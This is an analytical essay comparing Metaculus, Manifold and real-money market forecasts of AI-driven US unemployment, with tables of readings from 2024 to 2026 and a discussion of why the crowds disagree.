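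Forecasts for a single year look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6%, and their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. These errors were smaller than Todd's, but the larger ones also underestimated AI.

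Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. They underestimated what AI would be able to do, but not how many jobs it would eliminate.

### Does fast progress mean fast job loss?

The case for rapid job loss rests on how quickly the share of freelance projects AI could do rose, from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. If AI can soon do nearly all of them for less than a professional charges, employers will have little reason to keep paying professionals. The Hub's forecasts would then be too mild, for the same reason the benchmark forecasts were.

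But a freelance project is easier to hand over than a job. It comes with a written brief and the necessary files, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as tutoring or customer service. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on their own institute's regular work, including graphic design and research planning, and the best models scored 65% on average. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but only for tasks done on a computer, which are only part of the work in most jobs.

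A few tasks that AI can't do reliably can protect a whole job from automation. Economists call this the O-ring problem, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and AI succeeds at each one 90% of the time. It completes the job only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the employer still needs a person. At 99% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. This protection could therefore last for years and then disappear quickly.

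Adoption takes time as well. Only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus, and the Hub's median forecasts are 52% for 2030 and 67% for 2035. Patrick Molgaard argues that new companies will need years to displace old ones, which would also slow adoption. But another forecaster on the Hub expects heavy users of AI to put pressure on their competitors, which could shorten the delay.

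Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. If AI halves the labour needed for a piece of software and customers buy twice as much software, the number of developers stays the same. But once AI does the whole job, meeting extra demand requires more computing and no additional developers.

People could then move to in-person work. In the cautious version of Epoch AI's economic model of this shift, remote and in-person work are poor substitutes. Output, relative to today, is 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N), where R and N are the amounts of remote and in-person labour, each starting at 1. If AI makes remote labour almost unlimited, 0.34/R approaches zero and output approaches 1.5 × N. If half of the displaced remote workers take in-person jobs, N rises by about a quarter and output nearly doubles. In-person workers become the bottleneck and earn almost all of the income. In the version Epoch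 AI considers more likely, output grows more than tenfold.

The Hub's forecasters don't expect AI to be doing anything close to most remote work by 2035. Their median forecast is that labour productivity will rise 27.5% in ten years (middle half 17.5% to 40.2%; 42 forecasters), or about 2.5% a year. Output per worker would rise much faster if AI were doing most remote work and new demand were keeping people employed. The forecasters must therefore expect mild effects on jobs mainly because they think adoption will be slow and AI will still be unable to do some tasks.

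Forecasters also seem to have become less confident in new demand since the summer. In June, the Metaculus upper quartile for software developers in 2035 was +25%, meaning forecasters saw a one-in-four chance of employment growth at least that large. By December it had fallen to +5%, while the lower quartile had barely moved, from −35% to −32%. The upper quartiles for financial specialists, designers and sales representatives fell by 12 to 16 points. But construction's fell by 14, so some of the decline is probably due to forecasters narrowing forecasts that were too wide at first.

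## Did ChatGPT and the warnings of 2025 move the forecasts, and do other markets agree?

Metaculus forecasters came to see mass unemployment as more likely after 2024, but no single event clearly changed their minds. Between autumn 2024 and November 2025, their probability of US unemployment reaching 10% before 2031 rose from 39% to 55%. Most of their other forecasts barely moved, or moved as new people joined. Traders on Manifold gave only an 18% chance that AI would cause unemployment above 10%, but differences between the two questions explain about half of the gap with Metaculus.

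| Metaculus question | Earliest reading (forecasters) | Next reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10% before 2031 | 39%, autumn 2024 | 55%, November 2025 (51) | 50%, June 2026 (59) |
| Average unemployment rate in 2027 | 6.16%, February 2025 (14) | 5.99%, October 2025 (17) | 6.19%, February 2026 |
| Participation rate, January 2035 | 52.9%, March 2025 (7) | 55.6%, July 2025 (8) | 50.1%, June 2026 (9) |
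| Recent graduates' unemployment at 20% or more before 2030 | 33.3%, October 2025 (44) | 34%, November 2025 (46) | – |
| 20 million private-sector layoffs in a quarter before 2030 | 7%, October 2025 (14) | 16%, June 2026 (33) | – |
| Knowledge-sector jobs fall more than 1% in a month before 2030 | 50%, October 2025 (3) | 48%, 4 June 2026 (11) | 6%, 20 June 2026 (11) |

Nobody can measure ChatGPT's effect on these forecasts from the public snapshots. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Metaculus question on participation in 2035 opened twelve days later, and txmerritt opened the question about 10% unemployment in September 2023. The question on unemployment in 2027 opened before ChatGPT came out, in July 2022, but the earliest snapshot of Metaculus's forecast is from February 2025.

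Before ChatGPT, forecasters were good at predicting unemployment a few months ahead. In *What will be the US unemployment rate in October 2022?* (Barnett, 2022), forty people forecast a rate of 3.69%, and the actual rate was 3.7%. Their forecast doesn't show what they expected AI to do to jobs over a decade.

### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He didn't give a probability. Anthropic's own researchers have since modelled modest, substantial and extreme scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate by 2030.

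The forecasts with readings closest in date to the warning didn't become more pessimistic. The forecast for unemployment in 2027 was slightly lower in October 2025 than in February. The Metaculus median for labour-force participation in 2035 was almost three points higher in July than in March, so forecasters expected more people to be working or looking for work. But that question gained only one forecaster between March and July, and the newest of its eight forecasts carries 24% of the weight.

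Manifold's market *Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?* closely matches Amodei's claim. Traders put the chance at 19% in April 2025, the month before his warning, and it was still 19% in October. Perhaps they had already heard similar warnings, or doubted this one.

The only large rise that spans the warning is on Metaculus, from 39% to 55%. The 39% figure appeared beside pedroacosta's *Will the US unemployment rate exceed 5% before 2025?* in autumn 2024, more than a year before the 55% reading, and a lot happened in between.

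The probability that an event happens by a fixed deadline should fall as months pass without it. If the risk were the same every month, 39% in autumn 2024 would have fallen to about 33% by November 2025. The forecast instead rose to 55%, so the rise adjusted for time was about 22 points rather than 16. On the same assumption, 55% would have fallen to 51% by June 2026, so the actual fall to 50% is probably not a sign of growing optimism. But if forecasters expect most of the risk near the end of the decade, a few months without the event should hardly change the probability, and the fall would reflect a real change of view.

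The question gained eight forecasters between November 2025 and June 2026. If their forecasts were also the eight most recent, they carried about 46% of the weight in the median, enough to shift it even if no one else changed their forecast.

Fear of a recession could also have raised the forecast, without any change in views about AI. Unemployment rose from an average of 4.0% in 2024 to 4.5% by November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. A question listed beside Barnett's is about unemployment after the next market crash, and the median forecast from 21 people was 9.43% in October 2025.

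Manifold's prices suggest that the tariffs affected forecasts more than Amodei's warning did. In January 2025, traders put the chance of 10% unemployment between the 2024 and 2028 elections at 20%, according to the list beside Manifold's *Will unemployment in the US be higher in September 2026*. The chance had risen to 27% by April, according to *Between Oct 15 2023 and EOY 2028, will the US unemployment rate*. By September, after Amodei's warning, it had fallen to 24%, according to the list beside *If Trump wins, what will the US unemployment rate be*.

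Amodei may have had more influence on which questions people asked. The question about 20% unemployment among recent graduates opened on 14 July 2025, seven weeks after the interview, and Metaculus credits it to the AI Diffusion community. The question about knowledge-sector jobs opened a day later. Both are close to the subject of Amodei's warning, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. Neither has a forecast from before the warning.

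### When a few people move the number

The probability of mass layoffs on Metaculus more than doubled in eight months, but this may be largely because new forecasters joined. In October 2025, the list beside Metaculus' *Will unemployed US citizens be provided with average benefits* (2025) showed a 7% chance of 20 million layoffs in one quarter, or about one in eight Americans with a job. The layoffs question had 14 forecasters then. By June 2026 it had 33, and the probability was 16%. If the 19 newcomers had also made the most recent forecasts, they would have carried 92% of the weight, so the original 14 may not have changed their minds.

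Metaculus' *Will employment in US knowledge-intensive sectors (NAICS 52 and 54) decline* (2025) covers finance, insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services. Its forecast changed even more sharply, falling from 48% to 6% within sixteen days in June 2026, with no new forecasters. Metaculus listed ten comments both times, so nobody had posted an explanation.

Three people could have caused this. Under Metaculus's weighting, the three newest of 11 forecasts carry 49.8% of the weight. Suppose one older forecast was near 5% and the other ten were near 50%. If three of those ten forecasters then moved to about 5%, the lower group would hold more than half the weight, and the median would drop straight to about 5% even if the other seven did nothing. The list on 4 June may instead have displayed an out-of-date figure. Either way, someone who looked up the question in early June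 would have seen a very different forecast from someone who looked two weeks later.

### The Labor Hub since April

The Labor Hub has more forecasters and publishes all its figures together, so changes in its forecasts are easier to interpret. The table gives the median forecasts for 2035, with the number of forecasters where Metaculus reported it.

| Forecast for 2035 | April 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
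|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment, change from 2025 | About −3% | −2.02% (37) | −2.24% (61) |
| Software developers, change from 2025 | – | −8.11% (42) | −10.41% (61) |
| New graduates' unemployment rate | 12% | 11.61% (30) | 10.52% (54) |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 6.14% | 4.81% (29) | 3.92% (50) |

The median forecast for long-term unemployment has fallen by more than a third since Metaculus launched the Hub. The economy may be part of the reason, as unemployment fell by half a percentage point in the year to November. Traders on Kalshi put the chance of a recession in 2026 at almost zero on 8 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). But one good year should have little effect on a forecast for 2035, so the arrival of new forecasters is probably at least as important.

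For software developers, the median forecast for 2035 fell by about two points after June, but the forecast for 2030 rose from −7.85% to −6.65%. Forecasters now expect developers to lose more jobs in total, but later.

The forecast for total employment has hardly changed since June, but the forecast for employment if AI stagnates has risen. In June, Metaculus forecasters expected that, if AI stagnated, employment in 2035 would be 0.17% below its 2025 level. By December, they expected it to be 0.69% above. The gap between the forecasts with and without stagnation therefore grew from 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Forecasters seem to have become more optimistic about the rest of the economy and more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, and these two changes nearly cancel out in the total. However, the number of people answering the stagnation question grew from 29 to 48 over those six months,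 which could account for much of the change.

### Manifold's markets on unemployment

A Manifold market can be directly about whether AI caused something, because its creator can decide the answer by judgement. The creator of the market on AI and 10% unemployment says the outcome is "ultimately" a judgement call, and sets some rules. AI must be directly responsible for at least three percentage points of the unemployment rate, either by taking over jobs or by making workers more productive. A pandemic that pushes unemployment above 10% counts only if the jobs then fail to return because AI has taken them. The creator will rely on "sober economic analysis" and wait at least six months after a spike before resolving the market yes.

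| Manifold market | Traders' probabilities |
|---|---|
| AI causes unemployment above 10% before 2030 | 19% (April 2025), 19% (October 2025), 18% (December 2025) |
| Unemployment of 10% or more before 2030, any cause | 23% (January 2025) |
| Unemployment above 10% before 2030, any cause | 25% (April 2025) |
| AI causes a visible break in economic trends by 2028 | 23% (October 2025), 31% (December 2025), 44% (February 2026) |
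| Unemployment above 18% in February 2029 | 11% (April 2026) |

In April 2025 the market on AI was at 19% and the market on any cause was at 25%. That left only 6 percentage points for recessions, financial crises and pandemics in which AI plays no large part. Based on the historical record alone, unemployment had about a 17% chance of reaching 10% in the remaining time. If traders were right about AI, the market on any cause should have been at about 30%.

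Traders seem to have become more confident in AI's economic effects without expecting more unemployment. Between October and December 2025, Manifold's *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line* rose by eight points, while the AI unemployment market fell by one. A boom in productivity or GDP would be enough for the first market to resolve yes, even if nobody lost a job. The break must be clearly larger than ordinary yearly variation, and the creator will decide based on their impression of what economists think. A crash caused by an AI bubble bursting doesn't count.

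The traders arguing against a visible break mostly cite delays. One thinks the break would have to start by mid-2027, because statistics are published months late and economists need time to agree on a cause. Another points out that AI could make major scientific discoveries in 2027 and double the stock market with almost no effect on GDP in 2028.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

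The Metaculus forecast was 55% in November 2025, 37 points above the Manifold price of 18% a month later. The Metaculus question covers unemployment of 10% or more, from any cause, before 2031. The Manifold question requires unemployment above 10%, with at least three points due to AI, before 2030. Adjusting the Metaculus forecast to fit Manifold's terms gives the following.

| | Probability |
|---|---|
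| Metaculus, November 2025 | 55% |
| With the deadline a year earlier | 47% |
| With at least three points due to AI | 36% |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 18% |

The second row assumes the same risk every month. If forecasters think the risk is highest in 2030, moving the deadline would lower the probability further. The third row uses Manifold's prices from April 2025, when the AI market's probability was 76% of the any-cause market's (19 ÷ 25). Those prices look inconsistent, but the historical record gives a similar result. If crises unrelated to AI have about a 15% chance of producing 10% unemployment before 2030, and are independent of AI, then an overall chance of 47% implies about 38% for AI.

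The difference between the Metaculus and Manifold thresholds matters little, because unemployment rarely peaks so close to 10%. The October 2009 peak of exactly 10.0% would count on Metaculus but not on Manifold.

The differences in deadline and cause therefore explain about 19 of the 37 points, and the other 18 are a real disagreement. Even after the adjustments, Metaculus forecasters think mass unemployment caused by AI is about twice as likely as Manifold traders do.

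### Which crowd is more believable?

Manifold gives every new user 1,000 mana, its play currency, for free, so losing it costs no money. Some traders have far more, and one offered to bet 50,000 mana at 55% against a visible break. A few accounts with large balances can therefore keep a price from moving.

Some of the prices make little sense. In January 2025, Manifold traders gave a 23% chance of unemployment reaching 10% before 2030 and a 21% chance of it reaching 20%. Together, these imply that if unemployment reached 10%, it would have a 91% chance of going on to 20%. Traders have also overestimated short-term unemployment. In April 2025, they gave a 70% chance of it reaching 5.5% that year, but in November it was 4.5%. In December 2025, the list beside Manifold's *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase* showed a 36% chance of unemployment above 6% in 2026. With one month's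 figure left to report, the rate is 4.0%.

Wrong prices are harder to correct when a market takes years to resolve. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that markets fail on long-horizon questions, despite the usual defence that anyone who notices a wrong price can profit by betting against it. One example is Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, which covers a bet that the writer Freddie deBoer proposed to the blogger Scott Alexander, that 17 economic measures would all stay within wide limits until February 2029. In April 2026, traders gave an 11% chance that unemployment would be above 18% on that date. Someone certain that it wouldn't be could pay 89 mana for a share worth 100 almost three years later, a return of about 4% a year. Most traders have better uses for their mana, so the 11% may stay too high.

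At today's participation rate, unemployment of 18% would lower the employment-population ratio to 50.7%, below its Covid low of 51.3%. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a return to that low in 2030, so Manifold's traders are more pessimistic about this extreme outcome.

But the long wait doesn't explain why Manifold is less pessimistic about AI causing 10% unemployment. Anyone who believed the adjusted Metaculus figure of 36% could buy shares at 18 and expect to double their mana in four years, a return of 19% a year. Traders either don't believe that figure or doubt that the creator would resolve the market yes. For doubt about the creator to explain the whole difference, traders would have to expect a refusal half the time when AI really was the cause. Economists might well disagree about three percentage points, but half the time seems a lot.

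Metaculus's question avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but a few recent forecasts can move the median. It had 59 forecasters in June 2026, which isn't especially few for this subject, since Manifold's AI market had only 150 traders in April 2025. The Manifold price is probably too low if it reflects traders' doubts about the judge, and the Metaculus forecast may be too high if people worried about AI are more likely to answer. A probability between 18% and 36% seems more reasonable than either.

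Real-money markets can't settle the disagreement because their contracts on peak unemployment have much earlier deadlines. In February 2026, near-term prices on Kalshi implied a 17% chance of unemployment above 6% and a 4% chance of it passing 10%, according to *AI Employment Futures*. In June, Accrue's *Will US unemployment reach at least 10.0% in 2026?* listed a contract, apparently from Polymarket, at 6 cents for a share that pays a dollar. If the risk were equal every month, the Metaculus forecast of 50% before 2031 would imply about 8% by the end of 2026, which looks surprisingly close to the price Accrue listed.

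The six-cent price was a weak forecast, however, because so little money was traded. Accrue's *How high will US unemployment go in 2026?* shows that traders had exchanged $163 in the previous day across all five contracts on peak unemployment. One of the listed top traders had bet about five dollars on 10% unemployment, buying 105 shares at 4.8 cents each. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so those shares will almost certainly be worthless when the December figure comes out.
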